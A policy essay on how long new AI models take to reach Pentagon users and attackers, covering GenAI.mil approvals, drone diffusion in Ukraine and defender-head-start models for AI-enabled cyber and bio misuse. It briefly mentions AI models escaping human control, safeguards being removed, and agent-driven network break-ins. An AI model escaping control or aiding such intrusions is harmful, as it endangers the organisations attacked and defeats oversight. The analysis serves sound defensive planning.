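Karen Dahut, who runs Google's government business, gave the eight-week figure in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) and presented it as fast. Some users had tried a preview for several weeks by then, so their wait was shorter and may have been close to the target.

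The release dates for the OpenAI models come from Nolan's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* (2026) and Tarre's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) quotes a source who called the model on offer in August "5.4 Terra". OpenAI introduced the Terra name with GPT-5.6, so the table is based on the assumption that the source meant the GPT-5.4 released in March.

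GPT-5.4 shows how an official delay can erase a technical lead. The open model GLM-5.2 scored about the same on the Artificial Analysis index, and anyone could download it in June, about eleven weeks before the department's staff got GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 did worse on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the two models may not have been equally useful. But staff could hardly have been far ahead of someone who had the hardware to run GLM-5.2 and didn't have to wait for approval.

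These delays are still much shorter than some earlier ones. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud. That cloud was cut off from the internet and held far more sensitive data than GenAI.mil does, so the comparison overstates the recent improvement.

### What fills the interval

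OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was coming to the site. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official said in June that it would probably arrive in early July. It arrived 203 days after the February announcement.

Security work took up much of that time. GenAI.mil handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and its models have cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorisation for cloud services that store such data. The commercial ChatGPT can't hold this data, so engineers had to build a separate version. A former defence official who had worked on these tests called the process "arduous". The team has to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people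 will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency checks whether attackers could enter it or the model could escape.

Most of this work only has to be done once. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an upgrade to an existing service, which probably explains much of the difference between eight weeks and six months. Another reason, according to Dahut, is that Google uses software to separate government customers within its commercial cloud, so it doesn't have to build and accredit separate data centres. GPT-5.6 will be a better test of how fast OpenAI can deliver an update, although GPT-5.6 had already missed the 30-day target on the day ChatGPT arrived.

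Approval for one network doesn't cover the others. The January strategy promised models at all classification levels, but in September James Mazol, a senior research official, was still describing the secret and top-secret versions as plans, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). Some staff already had commercial models on classified systems through other products, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System.

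Disputes over contract terms can keep a technically ready model from users. The department had planned to offer Anthropic's Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. Talks failed, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Claude never reached the site. In late August a federal judge ruled the department's actions illegal, but a second case was still in progress in September.

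The dispute also affected people who already had Claude on classified systems. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in September that about 90% of this classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael argued that relying on a single supplier had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any company can fall behind. Having several approved models makes switching faster, but each model must first pass the security process.

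Even an approved model may lack the connections to other software that make it useful. One anonymous official told Vincent that, by their estimate, 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil offered no way for other programs to call the model, and the official couldn't use it inside an email inbox. A newer model on the same site would do little to reduce the difference in time.

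The official also complained about being unable to build agents. MeriTalk reported in March that the department had launched a tool for building custom assistants without coding, and staff had made more than 100,000 of them by late April. The official may have meant agents that could act in other software, or may not have known about the tool.

Training addresses that second possibility. The department offers free courses for each model, and *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that helps units such as the 82nd Airborne Division fit the tools into their work. According to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, Michael has blamed the department's low use of AI before GenAI.mil on confusion about where to find it and what the rules allowed. A shortage of computing power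 may become the next obstacle. Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, said in September that the department didn't have enough capacity for all the AI that companies were adding to their products.

The Barrier Removal Board can shorten only some of this delay, because it can waive a form or a review but can't supply chips or do the security agencies' testing.

NATO's military headquarters announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven from Palantir six months after setting out what it needed, and called this one of the fastest purchases in the alliance's history. It planned to start using the system within 30 days. NATO was buying a finished product for use mainly by headquarters staff, and the US military had already used it for years, so NATO avoided much of the work that ChatGPT required. The six months are counted from NATO's statement of needs, so they don't show how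 old the underlying models were.

### How many people use GenAI.mil, and for what

About 1.7 million people, more than half of the workforce, had used GenAI.mil by September 2026. Mazol estimated that half a million of them used it nearly every day. A day after Harper's report, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure higher than the 1.7 million total. The two figures can't both be right if they cover the same group of people, and the department hasn't explained the difference.

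Accounts of earlier use also differ. Mazol said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory opened its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, in June 2024, and that it attracted 700,000 users before it closed. Many of GenAI.mil's users had therefore probably used an official chatbot before, and the new site gave them a much stronger model.

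All of these figures measure adoption, which Hegseth pushed hard. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes his instruction that every member of the department should log in and use AI daily. The 1.7 million includes anyone who logged in once to satisfy a commander.

The department told Congress in May that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the site to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. Military Times (2026) reports that this normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The department also said that a user at Navy Recruiting Command had built a personnel database in three months, a job expected to take several years, and that a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency had cut the time needed to draft work specifications from weeks to hours.

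These are large savings, but the department chose the examples, and nobody has published a comparison with similar teams working without AI or an assessment of the operations order's quality. The writers were also trained planners, so their success doesn't show what a clerk or a new recruit could do with the same model.

### How soon an adversary can use it

A foreign military can skip the American approval process but has its own delays. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted one of Meta's open Llama models to answer military questions. They had described the adapted model in a paper that June, at least eleven months after Meta released the original. The paper presented a research prototype, so ordinary Chinese units would have received the model later, if at all. States can also steal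 a closed model's weights, train their own model on its outputs or, as Commey notes, buy access through intermediaries.

Very little is public about how ordinary soldiers in other countries use language models. Small drones are a better-documented case of a cheap civilian technology spreading through armies.

Armed groups adopted consumer drones early. The Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a quadcopter that beginners could fly, in January 2013. About four years later, during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State was regularly dropping grenades from similar drones, although it had no aircraft industry.

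Ukrainian volunteers had flown civilian drones since the fighting of 2014, so some units could use shop-bought quadcopters for observation almost as soon as Russia launched its full invasion in February 2022. Attack drones took longer to come into wide use. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target. Volunteers were building them from racing-drone parts in 2022, for a few hundred dollars each, and by the second half of 2023 both armies were using them widely. In December 2023 President Zelensky promised a million drones for the following year.

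Pilots needed weeks of training, and most attacks still failed. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones didn't reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the part of the front, but that small drones still accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment.

Automatic guidance was meant to reduce the skill pilots need. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that this raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%, though the figures did not come from a controlled trial. Bondar also estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones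 in 2024, when it was producing nearly two million drones a year. More than a year after the first working versions appeared, about one drone in 200 had the feature, and an ordinary unit was unlikely to receive one.

Ukraine's early advantage with FPV drones didn't last. Russia copied them and increased production, and both armies covered the front with jammers. In 2024 Russia introduced drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, and Ukraine had its own in wide use the next year. Once both armies had drones in large numbers, neither could move vehicles or infantry safely near the front. Drones no longer gave either army a clear lead, though a force without them would have been much worse off.

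Downloadable models would spread differently from drones. RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and each one had to be built, paid for and carried to the front. An army that copies a drone's design still needs a factory to build it. A model's weights can reach a thousand units in a day and don't wear out with use, though somebody still needs the hardware to run them. Downloads are also harder for foreign intelligence services to track than drone factories and shipments. The drone timeline is therefore a poor guide to how fast a model's files will spread, but a better one to how long soldiers take to learn a new tool and reorganise around it. Guidance software falls in between, because an army can copy it freely but needs a camera and a small computer on every drone.

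### A five-year programme and a four-month model

Suppose an army starts a five-year programme for a system that plans the supply of fuel and ammunition. It chooses a language model at the end of the second year and delivers the system at the end of the fifth. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 about four months apart. If that gap counts as one generation and the contract fixes the model, the model is nine generations behind when soldiers first use it and falls another three behind each year.

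The army could instead fix the data connections, the security requirements and the tests, and let the supplier replace the model. Soldiers would then be behind by

average generations behind = delay per update ÷ time between generations.

With GPT-5.4's delay of 179 days, they would be about one and a half generations behind on average. With Gemini's delay of eight weeks, they would be about half a generation behind, and with the 30-day target, about a quarter. Reducing the lag from nine generations to one and a half depends on how the contract is written, and that reduction matters far more than shortening approval by a few more weeks.

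Hegseth's strategy takes this approach by requiring modular systems whose parts other companies can replace without the main contractor's help. The trucks, radios and networks can still follow a five-year schedule, but replacing the model means testing the whole system again, because a new model may handle the same request differently. If testing takes six weeks, the army can't meet a 30-day target unless its testers get the model before the public does. If it takes five months, they will still be testing one model when the next comes out, and will have to skip some.

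### Fielding fast or testing longer

Hegseth argues for speed because he expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Evidence from GenAI.mil gives him some support, since slow approval kept staff on older models while equally strong ones were free to download. When people have a better tool at home, some will also be tempted to use it for work that should stay on government systems. Earlier access also lets people start learning sooner, since they learn by using a tool. One official told Vincent that nobody on the team may bring in a document they haven't run through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn.

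Ukraine's experience with drones also supports early fielding, up to a point. Ukraine benefited greatly from a weapon that failed most of the time, because each failure cost little and the pilot could usually see it. Errors in text are harder to notice. A fuel estimate that is wrong by half looks just like a correct one, and members of the public in the medical trial did little better than chance at picking the right answer from a chatbot's suggestions.

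Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes an outside expert who warned that these systems can be quite unreliable and people may trust them too much. Governments can make the same mistake. Nathan Labenz says in his introduction to *Helen Toner*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that he was amazed to learn from Toner's research that some countries, most prominently Russia, have published military doctrines that seem to ignore how unreliable current AI is.

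The clearest evidence of harm from haste comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian department that runs hospitals for former service members. Its inspector general found that the department had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight. FedScoop (2026) reports that this created "risks for patient safety" and limited the department's ability to monitor errors. The finding concerns missing safeguards and does not establish how often the tools gave bad advice. Without a record of errors, the department can't tell whether it adopted the tools too quickly.

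No comparable findings about GenAI.mil are public yet. In June 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General opened a follow-up evaluation of its earlier recommendations on AI (*Project Announcement*, 2026). Officials and OpenAI have said they don't want the site's models used in combat. Keeping them out of combat limits the damage from a bad answer, but a mistake in a supply plan can still leave a unit without fuel.

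Thirty days is probably reasonable for drafting and summarising, where a trained person reads the result and can correct it. It is too short to find out how untrained people perform with a new model. The sessions alone took eight weeks in the laboratory trial with biology novices, and data collection took nearly as long in the medical trial. An armed force could release a model quickly for paperwork and run a trial with untrained users before allowing the same model to advise on targets, medical care or ammunition. This would lengthen the lag for the uses where a wrong answer is hardest to spot.

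## What the lag is worth to policy planners

An armed force can decide how long its own staff wait for a new model. Governments worried about misuse have much less control over how long everyone else waits. The usability lag is valuable to them only if they can put a defence in place before it ends.

### Toner's argument

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues against trying to indefinitely prevent the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. Toner accepts most of the premises behind that approach, including that AI may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions. Toner disagrees about the remedy, and starts by distinguishing two kinds of policy target.

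A government that wants to know how fast the frontier of AI is advancing can watch the few companies with the largest computing clusters, because training the best model stays expensive. But for a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, the first model to reach it may be extremely expensive to train, and the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Toner says a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

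Preventing misuse means restricting a fixed capability, which gets harder every year. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

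Toner therefore wants governments to treat the time before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer and use it to build defences. For cyber attacks, they could train the operators of critical infrastructure, add the best models' abilities to widely used security software and plan for recovery. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these measures, many of which don't require AI, as a sketch rather than as expert recommendations.

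Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new capabilities, which postpones its end. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start sooner. Toner thought that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to doing this. In the Active Site trial, most novices with AI still failed at basic laboratory work. An early start could still be worthwhile, since defences are most useful if they are ready while novices are still failing.

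Toner's buffer ends when a capability is widely available. The usability lag extends that buffer for people who need better tools or more practice before they can use the capability. Toner's argument doesn't depend on this extra time, and it applies only to misuse by people. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

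Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the falling cost with a simple model. A developer spends an amount *i* on computing and gets a model with performance *p*:

p = f(i)

The function *f* improves over time as chips get cheaper and training methods need less computation. Each year, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys a better model (the performance effect).

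The access effect can be large. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better image-recognition methods halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months. If both rates applied to a model that cost $100 million to train, the cost of matching it would fall about 3.6-fold a year, to $28 million after one year, $8 million after two and about $2 million after three.

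A company that still spends $100 million gets a better model than before. The largest developers therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first and can stay ahead as those capabilities spread. Defenders who work with these developers may be able to find vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models can exploit them.

This advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field has little left to gain and others can catch up. Deepfakes are probably similar, because a picture that already fools people doesn't need to be much better. A better model may also be little help if attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

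The basic model covers only people who train their own AI. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else avoids the cost of training, so the capability can spread much sooner than it would through the access effect alone. They still need to acquire the hardware and skill to use it, and the cost of training is little help in estimating how long that takes.

### Adapting society instead of the model

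*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. Training a model to refuse requests changes the capability and restricting its release changes who gets it, whereas adaptation changes other parts of society. The paper compares this to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions.

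Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can intervene before any of the last three. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff and steal its secrets. The company can

- make its staff's contact details harder to find, so that the attack is harder to attempt (avoidance)
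- train staff to recognise such emails and limit who can open sensitive files, so that fewer attacks succeed (defence)
- keep some false documents on its servers, so that a successful theft does less damage (remedy).

The usability lag comes between a capability's spread and its use. Avoidance measures can lengthen it without changing any AI model. If DNA suppliers screen their orders, for example, a novice with perfect instructions still has to find another way to get the material. A remedy such as backup power for a hospital doesn't lengthen the lag, but it helps no matter when an attack comes or who is responsible. Remedies are therefore a good choice for planners who don't know how long the lag will last.

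### Can defenders finish in time?

Giving defenders early access to a model helps only if they finish their preparations before attackers can use a similar one. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this. Selected defenders get the model on day zero, and the developer releases it publicly at time τ. Defenders finish deploying their protection at a yearly rate μ, so their average time is 1/μ years. Adversaries obtain an adequate substitute at a yearly rate λ. The chance that a defender finishes before both the adversary and the public release is

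P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that the defender would finish before the adversary if the developer never released the model. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the release.

Suppose defenders take six months on average (μ = 2 per year), adversaries take 5.5 months on average (λ = 2.18 per year), and the public release comes after six months. Then P, the probability that the defender finishes before both the adversary and the release, is about 0.42, so the defender is more likely than not to be late.

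Suppose every adversary needs another three months to make the model usable, whether it comes from a substitute or from the public release. The defender has a 39% chance of finishing in those three months, when no adversary can use the model. In the other 61% of cases, the defender is where the first example started, with a 42% chance. P is therefore 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.42, or about 0.65. If the public release were immediately usable and only substitutes took the extra three months, P would be about 0.58.

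The same method shows how much other changes would matter.

| Change from the first example | P |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.42 |
| Adversaries need three more months | 0.65 |
| Defenders need three more months | 0.18 |
| Both need three more months | 0.42 |
| Public release after 12 months instead of six | 0.47 |
| Defenders take three months on average instead of six | 0.62 |

All these inputs are assumptions. The 5.5 months is the midpoint of the AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. It is the gap between two release dates, which may be very different from the time an adversary takes to acquire a model. A state might steal the weights within weeks, while a small gang might take months to notice that a suitable open model exists. Commey also counts an adversary's time up to the first effective use, so adding a usability lag to a direct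 measurement of that time would count the lag twice.

The comparisons between the rows are more useful than the probabilities. Doubling the time before public release raises P only from 0.42 to 0.47, and cancelling the release would raise it to just 0.48, because the adversary often finds a substitute anyway. Halving the defenders' average time raises P to 0.62. When adversaries have other sources, faster defence helps much more than a longer delay, which supports Toner's emphasis on what happens during the buffer.

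The formula describes one typical defender. If 1,000 hospitals each had these odds, about 420 would be protected in time on average, and attackers could choose among the rest. The actual number protected could be much lower, because an adversary who finds a substitute early would be ahead of nearly all the hospitals.

### Objections to relying on the lag

Skilled attackers may have no usability lag. A state's hackers can adapt an open model or build their own harness, and they can do more damage than a beginner. A planner should leave out the extra three months for them and use the lower figure of 0.42.

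The lag still matters for the larger number of people without those skills. Commey similarly distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, who look for substitutes, from opportunistic ones, who mostly use what is easy to get. With the inputs above, a sophisticated adversary has an 89% chance of finding a substitute within a year, so publishing the weights right away adds only 11 percentage points to its chance of having the capability by then. An opportunistic attacker with no other source gains nearly the whole capability. Planners could therefore prepare first for the attacks that skilled groups would attempt, and then for those that become dangerous only when thousands of people can try them.

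AI agents may remove the lag for everyone else too. This has partly happened in cyber attacks, where a low-skilled attacker was using agents to break into companies within months of the models' release. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* warns that models like Claude Mythos Preview could let many more governments and criminal groups carry out sophisticated hacking.

This objection is strong for work done entirely on computers, where planners should assume a usability lag of zero unless they have evidence of a longer one. It is weaker for biology, because an agent can plan an experiment, but a person or a laboratory still has to obtain the materials and equipment and carry out the work. Suppliers can make those steps harder however good the agent is. Laboratories that accept orders from anyone could weaken this protection, so they need to screen customers as well.

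Defenders also have a usability lag. If both groups need three more months, the delays cancel out and P returns to 0.42. If only defenders need them, P falls to 0.18. According to Just Security, organisations have for years taken weeks to months to install published security fixes, so the second case is realistic for many of them. In Commey's simulations with such delays, releasing open weights immediately was better than giving selected defenders a head start only when defenders in general could use the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries could.

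This makes the buffer less valuable, but it shows what to spend money on. A hospital that needs six months to install an urgent fix may gain more from a technician and a spare server to test it on than from access to a better model. Some defences, such as new vaccines, will take years however much governments spend, so work on them has to begin on the basis of a forecast.

The hardest objection to answer is that the lag can end suddenly. Once a skilled person packages a model in a simple tool, thousands of others can use it without repeating the work. Twenty days after Stable Diffusion's release, Mac owners got an image generator that needed no technical knowledge. Toner concedes that a new technique could also make already-downloaded models much better at hacking.

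Commey's formula assumes that each adversary finds a substitute independently and at a constant rate, so it can't account for an event that helps all of them at once. A planner can make a rough correction by averaging the two outcomes, weighted by their probability. If there is an even chance that a good tool is available as soon as the model is, the average of 0.42 and 0.65 is about 0.53. For irreversible harm, though, it would be safer to plan for 0.42 and not count on any further delay.

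### Early access for defenders

Developers and the US government have taken several measures that affect the lag, such as giving defenders a model before attackers can get anything similar. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave 11 founding partners and about 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview. Just Security reports that Anthropic also provided $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security work. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

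These programmes suit cyber security because a model that finds a flaw can also help fix it. But they mainly reach organisations with skilled staff. Many schools, hospitals and utilities can't afford advanced defences, and some depend on old systems for which no fixes exist. European governments had also had little access to Mythos when Just Security's article appeared. At least one group had already gained unauthorised access through an Anthropic vendor, so even a small programme may not keep outsiders from using the model.

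Smaller organisations might respond by moving to cloud services run by companies with early access. That could shorten their lag a lot, because the provider would install the fixes for them, but it would make everyone depend on a few companies.

Commey recommends tying early access to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a set number of months. For example, a developer could postpone wider release until the makers of the most widely used software have shipped their fixes. The developer would also need a final deadline, because adversaries keep looking for substitutes and a slow software maker could otherwise delay the release indefinitely.

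### Gold Eagle and the voluntary review

President Trump created the US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse by executive order on 2 June 2026 to help defenders act faster. The White House (2026) described it as a system for collecting vulnerability reports from industry, ranking them and telling government and private defenders what to fix. It had begun to receive and rank reports by July, but the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

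The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* reports that the programme seems to be a way to coordinate companies, with no sign that it can force them to fix anything. The White House also didn't say which agency would run it from day to day. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. That would help a company with too many warnings to read, but would do much less for one that knows what to fix and has nobody to do it.

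The same order called for a voluntary review of advanced models before their public release. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that developers can give the government and selected "trusted partners" up to 30 days of early access. The order says this doesn't authorise a licensing system. But Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Yicai that companies can't realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one.

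With the inputs from the first example, a 30-day window gives a typical defender only a 14% chance of finishing in time. That estimate is too pessimistic for a closed model, because the provider can still refuse attackers' requests and close their accounts after public release. However, a month is short for organisations that often need longer to install a single fix, so the review is likely to help the government and large software companies most.

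The review leaves out open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Yicai reports that government advisers told companies the exemption would apply for the time being. The framework's text wasn't public when the government finalised it in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it still wasn't.

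Leaving out open models is a serious gap, because nobody can recall their weights after release. Open models may also be released with few safeguards. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish that test.

Including open models would have limited benefit, since most of the best ones come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to join an American review. US officials can also test a model once its weights are public, as they did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but testing after release gives defenders no head start. Early access is possible for open models too, since Z.ai gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before it planned to publish the weights. The review could at least offer the same arrangement to any willing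 developer.

### Resilience and restriction

The case for restricting access is that some attacks could be catastrophic even if rare. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that all countries have an interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists, as they do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It proposes that governments track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, that developers protect their models' weights from theft, and that AI companies detect and block malicious use.

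Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which they define as a system's ability to withstand and adapt to harm. In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. The techniques are well known, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to stop the spread for longer would have to restrict open weights, then access to hosted models and perhaps the publication of research. If it relied on these controls alone, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat them.

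They also point to the history of software security. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found vulnerabilities on a scale people can't match. Defenders came to rely on these tools, partly because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The transition was still painful, because for a time teenagers could take down major websites.

That history may be too reassuring about newer models. Just Security argues that Mythos Preview stands out more for exploiting flaws by itself, possibly within minutes or hours, than for finding them. Attackers had exploited only 5 to 6% of known vulnerabilities, in part because doing so took experts a lot of time. If it no longer does, defenders will have to fix many flaws they could once safely leave for later.

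Resilience is also hard to organise. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, but protecting thousands of hospitals and water companies takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the US government has done this badly so far, and consider it one reason restrictions look attractive. Another is that governments find it easier to justify intervening in AI companies than in society at large.

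The two positions are closer in practice than their labels suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan think testing models before release could give defenders useful time. Toner supports delays before open release, and has found that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues are further from the others because they want lasting controls.

No release policy was best in a majority of Commey's simulations. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate open release with safeguards gave the best result in 44%, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the assumptions. Wider ranges raised the share for permanently controlled access to 32%. Permanently controlled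 access did best when misuse was severe and adversaries were slow to find substitutes.

For most cyber capabilities, the evidence favours a short restriction combined with much more spending on defence, because substitutes appear within months and fixes work against every attacker who uses the same flaw. The case for longer restriction is stronger in biology, where defences may take years and one successful attack could be catastrophic. Pilz and colleagues likewise advise governments to prepare ways to limit capabilities that strongly favour attackers before those capabilities spread. Even in biology, restriction only delays the spread, so the slow work on vaccines and disease monitoring has to begin at the same time.

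### What to record and when to review it

A planner needs a separate record for each capability and user group, because a single number for "the lag" would hide most of the differences that matter. The example below uses the break-ins that security researchers at OALABS described.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability | Breaking into a company's network with an agent doing most of the work |
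| User group | People with some technical background but little security training |
| A closed model that could do it | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 |
| First comparable open weights | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
| First known success by the group | Between February and June 2026, with closed models |
| First known success with open weights | Unknown |
| Success rate, including failed attempts | Unknown |
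| What the group still needs | A simple harness for an open model |
| Main defences and how long they take | Installing fixes, weeks to months |
| Share of likely victims already protected | Unknown |

Without the unknown entries, a reader might mistake the seven months between the two models' releases for the whole lag. The planner should also note which part of the lag each date measures and how good the evidence is. In this example, the evidence that the two models match comes from simulated networks, while the evidence of the break-ins comes from one attacker's logs. A record for a state hacking group would probably have the same model dates but no entry for a missing harness.

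Defenders need a similar record. Commey recommends measuring how long they take to turn access into tested, working protection, and how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work. A few practice exercises at ordinary hospitals would give better values for μ than any estimate based on model releases.

Commey lists four events that should lead to a review before the next generation of models:

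- a foreign developer publishes new weights
- the cost of running a model falls substantially
- users are found to have removed a model's safeguards
- defenders fail to deploy protection they had promised.

Because of the usability lag, a review should also follow when somebody releases a tool that lets the group use an open model without skills it previously needed, or when members of the group succeed in a trial or a real attack. Waiting for an attack would often mean acting too late, so planners should test new tools with a few untrained people as soon as they appear, using a harmless version of the task.

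Planners should also decide in advance how they will respond to each event. For instance, a hospital network could agree that if a simple attack tool for open models appears, it will install urgent fixes within two days and check that week that it can restore its patient records from backups. Staff would have to practise both before the tool appears.
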